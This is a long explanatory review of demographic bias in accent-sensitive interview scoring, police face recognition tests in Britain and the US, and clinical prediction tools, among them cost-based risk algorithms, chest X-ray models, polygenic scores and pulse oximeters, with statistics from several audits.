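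An unfair interview score can cause allocation harm, since employers use such scores to decide who gets to the next stage. When few people pass, even a modest penalty can greatly reduce a group's chances. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally good and their scores would follow the same bell curve, but the program takes a third of a standard deviation off one group's scores because of their accent. A cutoff that passes 10% of the other group would pass only about 5% of the penalised group. The rejected applicants might have no transcript error to point to.

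It is still unclear how general the effect is. *VIBE* (2026) measured how far speech models' open-ended answers changed with the speaker's accent, using recordings of real people. In a set of 24 speakers, the bias score averaged 8.25 for giving advice, the highest of five tasks, and 1.97 for reviewing a job candidate, the lowest. The same two tasks were highest and lowest with a second set of recordings, and the models ranked in much the same order, so this isn't likely to be an accident of one small sample. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models on multiple-choice questions and found them fairly robust to demographic factors such as the speaker's gender, but much more sensitive to the language of the question and the order of the answers.

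These studies gave the models different tasks, which could explain much of the disagreement. Accent has more room to affect a model's output when the model scores a spoken answer than when it picks an option from a list. An employer can check its own system by having people with different accents record the same answers and comparing the scores. Ideally, each accent would have several speakers, so that one person's pace or microphone doesn't determine the result.

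## Face recognition

Face recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and compares that list with the lists for other photographs. It gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match when the score passes a threshold. A false positive, or false match, links photographs of two different people. A false negative, or miss, fails to link two photographs of the same person.

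People use the term loosely for three different tasks:

- guessing a trait, such as sex or age, from a single face
- checking one face against one photograph, as a phone or a passport gate does
- searching a database for anyone who resembles the person in a photograph, as the police do

A face recognition program can be good at one task and bad at another. Even the same comparison software is more likely to produce a false match when it searches a database than when it checks one person's identity, because a search makes many comparisons. Suppose a system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. At a passport gate, an impostor has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. In a search of 180,000 photographs, someone who isn't in the database has about a 16% chance of being matched to somebody who is.

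### The early studies

The best-known audit in this field is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by sex and skin tone. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test a year later, all three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon's product, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified about 31% of darker-skinned women.

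None of the products tested in *Gender Shades* was matching faces, though the study is often used as evidence that police searches misidentify Black people. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) was the first large study of matching. It used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, made up of police mugshots with recorded race and other photographs with country of birth, from 24 countries in seven regions. According to NIST, nobody had previously studied demographic effects in database searches. False positives differed between groups much more than false negatives did. In one-to-one checks, many algorithms made 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

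Some developers have since reduced these gaps. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports that Idemia, a French company that supplies police forces and border agencies, announced near-identical false match rates across groups in a later NIST test. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) also claimed to be in the "top tier" for fairness in false positives in database searches. NIST ran the tests, but these descriptions of the results come from the vendor.

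### Why good photographs still give false matches

Misses usually result from problems with the photograph, which can affect some groups more than others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that a camera set up for lighter skin can underexpose darker skin, and that a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. Blur and ageing also cause misses. An organisation can therefore reduce some gaps in its miss rate by improving the lighting and adjusting the camera, without changing the algorithm.

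False matches, by contrast, occur even between well-lit, frontal portraits. Two strangers may look alike, and some algorithms give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than to pairs from another. NIST attributes this to training data that lacks variety, and to developers who do not train their algorithms to equalise false positive rates. Critics have faulted NIST for testing on unrealistically good photographs. NIST accepts that it lacks examples of every kind of bad photograph, but points out that the large gaps in false matches appear even with good ones. Poor photographs may widen or narrow those gaps, depending on the algorithm.

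At a single threshold, one algorithm falsely matched pairs of people of the same sex, age band and country at very different rates. The rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for the youngest Kenyan women and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. A developer who chose the threshold by testing only on young European men would not know the false match rates for the other groups.

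NIST's current test of database searches compares photographs from visa-style applications with border photographs of about 350,000 people. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for eastern European women who are not in the database return a false match. For one algorithm that NIST gives as an example, the rate for East Asian women is about 200 times as high, or about 40%. For another, no group's rate is more than three times that of the eastern European women. The gap between groups can therefore differ so much between suppliers that a general statement about face recognition is a poor guide to any one product.

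Part of the 200-fold difference comes from the database. For many algorithms, the false positive rate for a group is roughly

number of people from the group in the database × chance of a false match per comparison

NIST's database contains 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 eastern European women, so an East Asian woman has 3.4 times as many opportunities to match a stranger from her own group. Dividing by 3.4 leaves a difference of about 60-fold per comparison. The formula also gives a higher chance of a false match for a group that is rare in a database if the algorithm is bad enough at telling its members apart. NIST gives the example of a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 for women and 1 in 10 million for men. A search for a woman who isn't in the database then has a 20% chance of a false match, compared with 0.8% for a man who isn't in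 it.

In NIST's tests, face recognition algorithms tend to make more false matches for Asian and African faces, women, the old and the very young, with exceptions. NIST advises organisations to find out how their own algorithm behaves and to set the threshold based on the group with the highest false match rate. A stricter threshold reduces false matches for that group but causes more missed matches.

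### A test of the British police database

The government guide *Police use of facial recognition* describes three ways the British police use face recognition. Officers can search for a suspect after a crime, photograph someone in the street and search for them at once, or scan passers-by with live cameras. Every force in England and Wales makes searches after crimes, and together they make thousands a month. Staff compare a picture from a security camera, phone or doorbell with custody photographs in the Police National Database.

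In December 2025 the government published a test of the database's algorithm, made by the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, reported the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). Its researchers used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, along with some police cadets. They searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 custody photographs, with about 30,000 from each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups. The volunteer's own photograph was in the database in 3,513 searches, and the algorithm ranked it first in 3,510. The algorithm ranked it second in two of the other searches and could not process the picture in the third.

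These searches showed no gap, but they had no threshold and the person was always in the database. The laboratory ran another 3,914 searches with the volunteer's own photograph removed, so any match was false. The table gives the percentage of searches that returned a correct match when the person was in the database, and a false match when the person was not.

| Threshold | Correct: Asian | Correct: Black | Correct: White | False: Asian | False: Black | False: White | False: Black women |
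|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9 | 86.9 | 91.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 0.04 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 2.4 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 11.6 | 71.6 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the groups differ only in misses. At 0.8, their correct match rates are within a percentage point of each other, and they differ mainly in false matches. An auditor who tested only one kind of search could therefore have reported no gap worth mentioning at 0.8, or none at all at 0.9. The false match rate at 0.8 also differed greatly between Black women and Black men, which the group averages don't show. The rate for Black men was only 0.4%, but they had the lowest rate of correct matches at 0.9, at 83%.

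### Who bears each error

A false match in a search after a crime hurts someone in the database who looks like the person in the photograph and may become a suspect in a stranger's crime. The two usually belong to the same demographic group, so every search for an unknown Black woman mainly puts other Black women at risk. A miss may benefit an offender and harm the victim and the police. Lowering the threshold thus helps the police solve cases but exposes more people in the database to false suspicion, and at a threshold of 0.8 nearly all of those people are Asian or Black.

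Police investigations have commonly used face recognition without a similarity threshold, so the system returns a fixed number of candidates for every search. When the person isn't in the database, all the candidates are wrong, and the false positive rate is 100% for every group. This equality protects nobody, and the only safeguard against a false match is the officers who check the list.

Who gets falsely matched also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory calculated which groups' photographs would come top in false matches at a threshold of 0.7. When searches were divided equally between the six groups, Black women made up 37% of these false candidates and white men 4%. When the laboratory weighted the searches by arrest figures, in which Black women make up about 1% and white men 69%, Black women made up 9% of the false candidates and white men 29%. The laboratory concluded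 that the mix of searches can matter more than bias in the algorithm. Even so, Black women's share of the false candidates was about nine times their share of the searches.

Those calculations used equal numbers of each group in the database. A database that matched the arrest figures would hold many more white men and fewer Black women, which would narrow the gap. The laboratory's percentages therefore measure the algorithm's performance on a balanced database and do not predict the outcomes of real police searches.

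### How few people stand behind the figures

The test included thousands of searches, but only 60 Black women, 51 Black men and 168 white people. Each person appears in about ten searches of each kind, so the laboratory calculated its standard errors from people, not searches. The false match rate of 9.9% for Black women at 0.8 has a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 15%, but the difference from Black men is still clear.

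The figure of 0.04% for white people is much less reliable, because it is consistent with a single false match, for one white woman. On these figures, the false match rate for Black people was about 140 times the rate for white people. One more false match for a white person would have roughly halved that ratio but barely changed the difference of more than five percentage points.

The gap in correct matches at 0.9 is also less certain. The rate was 4.4 points lower for Black people than for white people, with an interval from about 0.4 to 8.4. The laboratory did not correct for its many comparisons. Correcting for just the three pairs of ethnic groups would leave this difference statistically insignificant, while the gap in false matches would easily remain significant.

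Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* puts the real database at more than 19 million custody photographs, over a hundred times the number in the test. If false matches grow in proportion to the number of photographs, a threshold of 0.85, which gave a false match in 0.2% of searches in the test, would give one in about a fifth of searches. This is a rough estimate, since the mix of people differs, but it shows why police could get false matches at 0.9 even though the test had none. Many of the security camera pictures that police use are also far less clear than the volunteers' pictures, which were in focus and had about 200 pixels between the eyes. Blurred pictures lower the scores of correct matches, so a strict threshold would probably miss more people in practice than it did in the test.

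### The dispute over the setting

The police had known about the bias for more than a year before the test was published, according to documents that journalists at Liberty Investigates and the Guardian obtained. The documents also show that forces had argued successfully against a measure to address the bias, because the measure produced fewer potential suspects.

The table shows why the forces objected. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost about seven correct matches in every hundred, even with good photographs, and a missed match can leave a serious crime unsolved. But the police can't tell from a fall in the number of potential suspects how many real suspects they have lost. At 0.7, a third of the searches for people who were not in the database returned a potential suspect, and all of those suspects were innocent. To settle the argument, the forces would need to count how many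 of the extra names returned at the lower setting were the right person, and how many innocent people officers investigated.

In its *Summary* of the test, the government responded by pointing to the officers who check the results. It said the police had reissued training and guidance on long-standing manual safeguards and updated their equality assessments. It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but called this "more by luck than design". It said the police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because someone who becomes a suspect after a false match may never learn how it happened.

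Cases in the United States show how badly human checks can fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false matches by March 2026. In one case, police detained Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant, so an officer who compared the footage with her could have caught the mistake. The count includes only cases that became public, and it can't be turned into an error rate without the number of searches.

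The pharmacy chain Rite Aid made similar mistakes when it used face recognition to look for shoplifters. Staff confronted customers after false matches and searched an 11-year-old girl. False positive rates were higher in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. US regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

The British inspectors published their report in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), they found that some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead, not evidence. Some checked too little before acting, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they acted inappropriately. Staff had also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. These findings undermine the government's reply, which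 depended on officers knowing and applying the safeguards. But the inspectors did not say that such failures were typical.

They also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. This is a privacy problem for the people in those photographs, and it also exposes them to a possible false match in every search.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office plans to use an algorithm from Idemia in a new national matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same volunteers and a nearly identical database. Every correct match scored at least 3,981, and no false match scored more than 3,051. Any threshold between those scores therefore gave no errors of either kind and no gap between groups.

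Outside that range, some differences between groups appeared. At a threshold low enough to give false matches in 5% of searches overall for people not in the database, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.8% for white men, though the differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant. At a threshold high enough to miss 5% of the people in the database, the algorithm correctly matched 97.4% of Asian, 95.2% of white and 92.5% of Black volunteers.

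Comparing the two algorithms when they make false matches about equally often gives a better idea of the improvement:

| | Cognitec, threshold 0.80 | Idemia, threshold 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| False matches, everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |

The new algorithm is clearly better on these photographs, and most of the gap between ethnic groups has gone. But the error-free range of thresholds may not exist in practice. In a database a hundred times as large, the most similar stranger will usually score higher, and a poor photograph will make the right person score lower. Either effect could make the two sets of scores overlap, and the police would again have to choose a threshold that trades misses against false matches. The laboratory noted that the threshold might need adjusting for image quality.

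In November 2026, the inspectors still described the algorithm in use as more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, so the planned replacement had evidently not yet solved the problem for the forces they examined. They also found no comprehensive legal framework for the technology. A week earlier, the government had promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

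### Live cameras, and being recognised too well

A live camera compares everyone who walks past with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. When it reports a match, an officer may stop the person. False matches therefore mainly harm passers-by, most of whom have no connection with the police.

A 2026 study of the live cameras used by Essex Police found that they correctly identified Black participants more often than others. Being recognised more often is a disadvantage for suspects, even though an ordinary measure of service quality would count it as better service. Suppose 100 wanted people from each of two ethnic groups walk past a camera, and it recognises 90 from the first group and 80 from the second. Everyone the police stop is on the watchlist, so nobody is misidentified, but equally wanted people have different chances of being stopped depending on their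 ethnicity. If the watchlist also included three times as large a share of the first group as of the second, members of the first group would be about 3.4 times as likely to be correctly matched and stopped. If the watchlist were of missing children, the same difference in recognition would benefit the first group.

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, reports in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that Essex Police paused its live face recognition cameras after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks. The regulator was still working with the force on those risks in March 2026.

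The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a test using video of 401 volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each. At a low threshold of 40, the software recognised 97.4% of Black volunteers and 94.2% of white ones. With a watchlist of 180,000 photographs, it also gave false alerts for 7.0% of Black volunteers' walks and 0.3% of white volunteers' walks. For Black women, the false alert rate was 10.2%. A higher rate of correct recognition can thus come with a higher rate of false alerts, which a study of correct matches alone would miss.

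At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the software recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men. The difference was not statistically significant, and some of it arose because more of the Black volunteers took part at Piccadilly Circus on a day when the software recognised 93% of everybody. On the worst day in Oxford Street, it recognised 84%.

Three people accounted for all seven false alerts at this threshold. The rates for each group imply that five of the seven came from one Black woman, whom the software wrongly matched on half of her walks. She would face the same risk each time she passed a camera using that watchlist. The laboratory classed the software as equitable at 55, partly because the differences in false alerts were not significant, but with so few alerts the test had little chance of detecting a gap.

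Watchlists in real use are smaller, which reduces false alerts for everybody. With 18,000 photographs and a threshold of 55, the laboratory expects one false alert for every 5,700 people. At that rate, the 38,000 or so people who passed on the busiest day of filming in Oxford Street would have triggered six or seven false alerts. In a trial in Western Australia, according to Bot Mutiny, police scanned 1.38 million faces, made 122 arrests and had nine incorrect alerts, or about one for every 153,000 faces and one for every 14 arrests. A civil liberties group disputes how the police calculated the error rate.

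The size of the watchlist also affected the laboratory's verdict on fairness. National police guidance suggests that false alerts should affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 people. At a threshold of 50, the expected rate for Black women is about 1 in 375 with a watchlist of 18,000 photographs and 1 in 3,750 with a watchlist of 1,800. The laboratory classed the first setting as not equitable and the second as equitable. Black women are equally overrepresented among false alerts with either watchlist, but far fewer of them would be stopped by mistake with the smaller one.

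## Clinical prediction

A clinical prediction model estimates something about a patient's health, such as whether an X-ray shows disease or whether the patient will need extra care next year. Researchers can rarely be as certain of a patient's real condition as they are of who is in a photograph used to test face recognition, so the model's errors are harder to detect. Developers train and test these models on whatever hospitals and insurers recorded, mostly diagnoses, bills and instrument readings. These records can differ from the patient's real condition, and the difference can be larger for some groups than for others. A model can therefore agree closely with every group's records and still serve one group badly.

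### Predicting cost in place of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses more help, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to find candidates. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer et al. (2019) studied one of the largest, with unusually full access to its inputs, its scores and the quantity its developer had trained it to predict.

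That quantity was money. From a year of insurance claims, the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Its inputs did not include race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Obermeyer's team compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients:

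| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and White patients with the same score had nearly equal costs, so the algorithm was well calibrated for cost, and an auditor who checked only cost would have passed it. But at the score that qualified patients for automatic consideration, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Laboratory results also showed more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at a given score.

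Both findings can hold because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill patients of other races, on average $1,801 a year less for the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose care costs $2,000 a year per condition in one group and $1,500 in another. Even a model that predicts cost perfectly will give the same score to a patient with six conditions in the first group and a patient with eight in the second, because both cost $12,000.

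Every patient in the study was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year versus 4.9) and nearly twice as many emergency visits, which suggests worse access to routine care. Obermeyer's team lists several possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. The study doesn't establish how much each one matters.

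To test the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients, with the same inputs and method, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
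| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training on chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, which then accounted for about a quarter less of the total cost but about 40% more of the illness. A health system might still prefer the first model if it wants to save money, but would choose the third if it wants to help the sickest patients.

The study's best-known figure is larger and comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, which are unavailable when a model makes its predictions, so 46.5% is a better measure of the size of the problem than of what a new label would achieve.

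The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million of its own patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and his co-authors then worked with the company on a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The experiment used existing data, so it does not show how many patients later received better care.

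Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, reports that Optum, the company behind the algorithm, called the study's conclusions "misleading", arguing that health systems use much more than cost to select patients. Doctors at the hospital in the study did have a say in who enrolled, but they changed the share of Black patients little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%. These figures come from one hospital, so doctors elsewhere may do better.

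Two later papers examine whether a developer could have caught the problem earlier. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional check as a reliable and well-measured target. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) tried a different check on 1,024 patients, estimating how much data a model needs to learn the pattern of each group's high-risk patients. The estimates for Black and white patients differed clearly when high risk was defined by total cost, but not when it was defined by chronic conditions. A check like this can flag a possible problem with little effort, but it can't prove that a label measures need, because a label could miss the same needs in both groups.

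### Diagnoses that nobody recorded

Replacing cost with chronic conditions works only as well as the records of those conditions. A diagnosis appears in a patient's file only if the patient sees a doctor, the doctor orders a test, and somebody enters the result as a diagnosis. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) measured how much disease the files miss among 186,449 people in UK Biobank, a British research project that tested every volunteer's blood at enrolment, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to.

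| | Diabetes | Chronic kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers with a blood value in the disease range but no record of the condition | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Share of these with a record five years later | 81% | 55% | 31% |

These percentages overstate missed disease, because one abnormal blood value is not a diagnosis. When the project retested volunteers with low haemoglobin a few years later, only 26% of those who still had no record of anaemia had a value in the anaemic range. But doctors often had evidence of disease and did not record a diagnosis. Among volunteers who initially had no record of kidney disease, only 37% had one within a year of a first abnormal kidney result in primary care.

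Among volunteers with unrecorded anaemia, the share whose anaemia was recorded within five years was 14 percentage points higher for non-white than for white volunteers, and 11 points higher in the most deprived fifth than in the least deprived. Differences in severity did not explain these gaps. Diabetes, by contrast, was recognised more slowly in non-white volunteers after adjustment for age, deprivation and other factors, although the unadjusted difference was not significant. The direction of the gap can change from one condition to the next, so an auditor can't assume that records always miss more disease in disadvantaged groups.

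Suppose 10% of the people in each of two groups have a disease, and the files record 80% of the cases in one group but 50% in the other. A model that matches the files perfectly will put the average risk at 8% in the first group and 5% in the second. A clinic that offers tests to people with the highest predicted risk will offer too few to the second group. An auditor who checks the model's calibration against the same files will not detect the problem.

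Jeong and colleagues also tested how unrecorded disease affects a model used to choose which undiagnosed people to test. If a clinic tested the 10% of people with the highest scores, it would find 23% to 29% fewer people with disease-range values using models trained on recorded diagnoses than using models trained on the blood tests. These reductions are for all volunteers together, so they don't show which groups had the largest reductions.

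Part of the explanation may be that a model trained on diagnoses learns to recognize who sees doctors. Among volunteers with blood sugar in the diabetic range, 99% of those with a recent blood sugar test already had a diabetes record, compared with 39% of those without a recent test. The researchers removed the codes for such tests from the inputs, but the number of appointments and prescriptions still indicates who is in regular contact with a clinic. The undiagnosed people whom the model should find are more often those without regular contact.

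Checking predictions against later diagnoses does not solve the problem either. Among the anaemia models built with one common method, the one that best predicted future diagnoses was the worst at identifying people whose haemoglobin was already low, so a hospital that used recorded diagnoses to choose among them would have picked the wrong model.

### X-rays and missed disease

Many developers train X-ray models on public collections of images, with labels that software has extracted from radiologists' written reports. One label, "no finding", means that the report mentions none of a list of diseases. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, asked how often models gave this label to patients whose reports did mention disease. They call it underdiagnosis. It matters most if a hospital uses the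 model to sort patients, because someone whom the model wrongly calls healthy waits longer for a doctor. (The paper counts these errors as false positives for "no finding". In a test for disease they would be false negatives.)

The researchers trained models on three American collections, separately and together, totalling 707,626 images. In the Boston collection, the only one that recorded race and insurance, underdiagnosis was more common among women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people with low incomes. Rates were often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. The results for sex and age were similar in the Stanford collection, except that the age group with the highest rate was 20 to 40. In the third collection, from a government research hospital, rates were highest for men and people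 over 80, though the sample of patients over 80 was small and the hospital admits only people with illnesses it studies.

Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis (disease found in healthy people). Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the model selectively calls these groups healthy, since random noise would have raised both kinds of error. This rules out noise but not a difference in case mix, which can produce the same pattern. In the invented clinic with the blood test, the group with less illness had about three times the other group's rate of missed illness and a third of its rate of false alarms, even though a normal result was equally reliable in both groups.

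In the X-ray study, a "no finding" result was more often correct for younger people than older people, and for women than men, even though the model missed a larger share of illness in young people and women. Differences in disease prevalence probably explain much of the age gap, but they are a less obvious explanation for the gaps by race and insurance.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reply that equal rates of underdiagnosis are desirable even when disease is less common in one group, because an ill member of that group still goes untreated. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, give the best argument against this, using lung cancer. They estimated the cancer risk of people in a large American screening trial and applied the recommended cutoff of 2%, the point at which the expected benefit of a scan equals its expected cost. The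 cutoff missed 44% of the Hispanic people with cancer, 28% of the Asian, 13% of the white and 10% of the Black. To bring all four rates to about 15%, a clinic would have to use these cutoffs:

- Hispanic people: 1.1%
- Asian people: 1.3%
- white people: 2.1%
- Black people: 2.3%

If error rates were made equal, a Black smoker with a 2.2% risk would lose a scan expected to help, and a Hispanic smoker with a 1.2% risk would get one expected to do more harm than good.

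The argument is sound if the estimated risks are accurate for every group. With X-rays, nobody can be sure they are, because the labels come from software that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that no one had checked this software's accuracy by group, and that radiologists may miss more disease in some groups. Errors in the labels could make the measured gap too large or too small. Suppose 100 people in a group are ill and radiologists miss 20 of them. A model that also misses those 20, along with 16 of the other 80, will have a measured underdiagnosis rate of 20%, when the true rate is 36%. If instead the software misreads reports on healthy patients and records a disease, the model's correct answers for those patients will count as missed illness.

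The comparison by race also left out about 100,000 images, because the Boston hospital's data included race and insurance only for patients it had admitted to intensive care. The gaps may differ in other patients, whom a sorting tool would mostly be used on.

Newer models still have these gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a model that learns from images and text together. In the Boston collection, its underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. Each group had more than 25,000 images, so chance can't explain a difference that large, but case mix could explain much of it. How hospitals take the images may also matter, as it did for the groups that Bissoto and colleagues found by searching X-rays.

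### Whether a correction survives a move

A developer who finds a gap can collect more data or change the training, then test again. Gulamali and colleagues used their estimate of how hard each group is to learn to decide whose X-rays to add. This cut the difference in ranking quality between groups by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the disease. But they tested the result on images set aside from the same data. Hospitals differ in their patients, machines and diagnostic practices, so a gap may reappear when the model is used at another hospital.

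In 2024, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues studied models that diagnose disease from medical images, using six collections of chest X-rays and images of skin and eyes. They found that the models use signs of patients' age, sex and race as shortcuts to a diagnosis. Existing methods could remove the resulting gaps on new images from the source of the training data, but the models that were among the fairest on those images were often not among the fairest on images from other sources. Models whose internal representations contained less demographic information tended to have smaller gaps on images from other sources.

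A shortcut helps only while the pattern behind it holds. If most elderly patients in one hospital's training data had an enlarged heart, a model can gain accuracy by treating signs of age on an X-ray as signs of heart disease. A developer can adjust the model until its errors balance across age groups at that hospital, but the same adjustment will be wrong at a hospital that X-rays healthy elderly people before routine surgery.

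Coots and colleagues describe a heart failure score that may have a similar weakness. American hospitals use it to help decide whom to admit to intensive and specialist care. In the data used to build the score, Black patients were less likely than others to die in hospital, so the score rates their risk as lower. One possible reason is that the Black patients who reached these hospitals had better access to care than most Black patients with heart failure. If so, at a hospital that mainly serves poor and uninsured people, the score could underestimate Black patients' risk of dying. A hospital that buys a model therefore needs to measure the model's gaps again on local patients, even if the developer has already reported and corrected them.

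### Genetic scores built on Europeans

A polygenic risk score estimates someone's inherited risk of a common condition, such as heart disease or diabetes, by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Each x is the number of copies of a variant that the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and each β is a weight. Researchers estimate the weights in genome-wide association studies, where they look for links between variants and health in very large numbers of people. According to *Ancestry, race and ethnicity*, 95.2% of the participants in such studies up to February 2023 were of European ancestry.

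The same article cites the best-known measurement of this effect, a 2019 study in which Alicia Martin and colleagues tested scores for 17 traits, such as height and the results of blood tests. Accuracy, meaning the share of the variation in a trait that the score explains, was 4.9 times lower in African populations than in European ones, and 2.5 times lower in East Asian populations. If a score explained 10% of the variation among Europeans, it would explain about 2% among Africans. Duncan and colleagues found that the median effect size of scores in people of African ancestry was only 42% of that in matched Europeans. The two results may be closer than they look, because an explained share that is 4.9 times lower corresponds to a correlation about 2.2 times lower, or 45% of the European figure.

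One cause is that most variants in a score are markers that don't affect the disease themselves. People tend to inherit a marker together with a nearby variant that does, and how reliably the two go together depends on a population's history. Suppose the correlation between the marker and the causal variant is 0.9 in Europeans and 0.4 in an African population. The marker then captures 0.9², or 81%, of the causal variant's contribution in the first population and 0.4², or 16%, in the second. Accuracy is about a fifth as high in the second population, even if the causal variant has the same effect on everybody.

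Another cause is that a variant may be rare in Europe and common elsewhere. A variant contributes variation in proportion to 2p(1 − p), where p is its frequency. If the frequency is 1% in Europeans and 20% in another population, this value is 0.02 for Europeans and 0.32 for the other population. A study of Europeans would need about 16 times as many people to detect the variant's effect equally well, so researchers may miss a variant that matters a great deal to the other population.

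Recruiting more people does not help if the equipment can't detect the relevant variants. Most studies use genotyping arrays, chips that read only a preselected set of variants. De La Vega and Bustamante (2018), in *Polygenic risk scores*, argue that the design of these chips adds to the distortion, and that studies need unbiased genotyping as well as more diverse participants.

Newer methods combine studies of several ancestries, so data from larger studies of other populations can supplement a small study of one. In 2023, Aniruddh Patel and colleagues used this approach to build a score for coronary heart disease, which was more strongly associated with the disease than earlier scores were in people of African, European, Hispanic and South Asian ancestry. Improving prediction for every group doesn't necessarily close the gap. If the share of variation explained rose from 10% to 12% in one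 group and from 2% to 3% in another, the ratio between them would fall from 5 to 4, but the difference would grow from 8 points to 9. Combining studies also works best for effects that populations share. Using markers that are correlated with a cause in only one population still requires data from that population. Rolf and colleagues' rule makes a similar distinction between what a model can learn from any group's examples and what it can learn only from a group's own.

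### Oxygen readings in darker skin

A pulse oximeter is a clip that estimates blood oxygen saturation, normally above about 95%, by shining red and infrared light through a finger. Blood absorbs the two kinds of light in different proportions depending on how much oxygen it carries. Skin pigment seems to affect how much light gets through, and the device tends to overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin. This can hide a dangerously low level, a condition doctors call occult (hidden) hypoxaemia.

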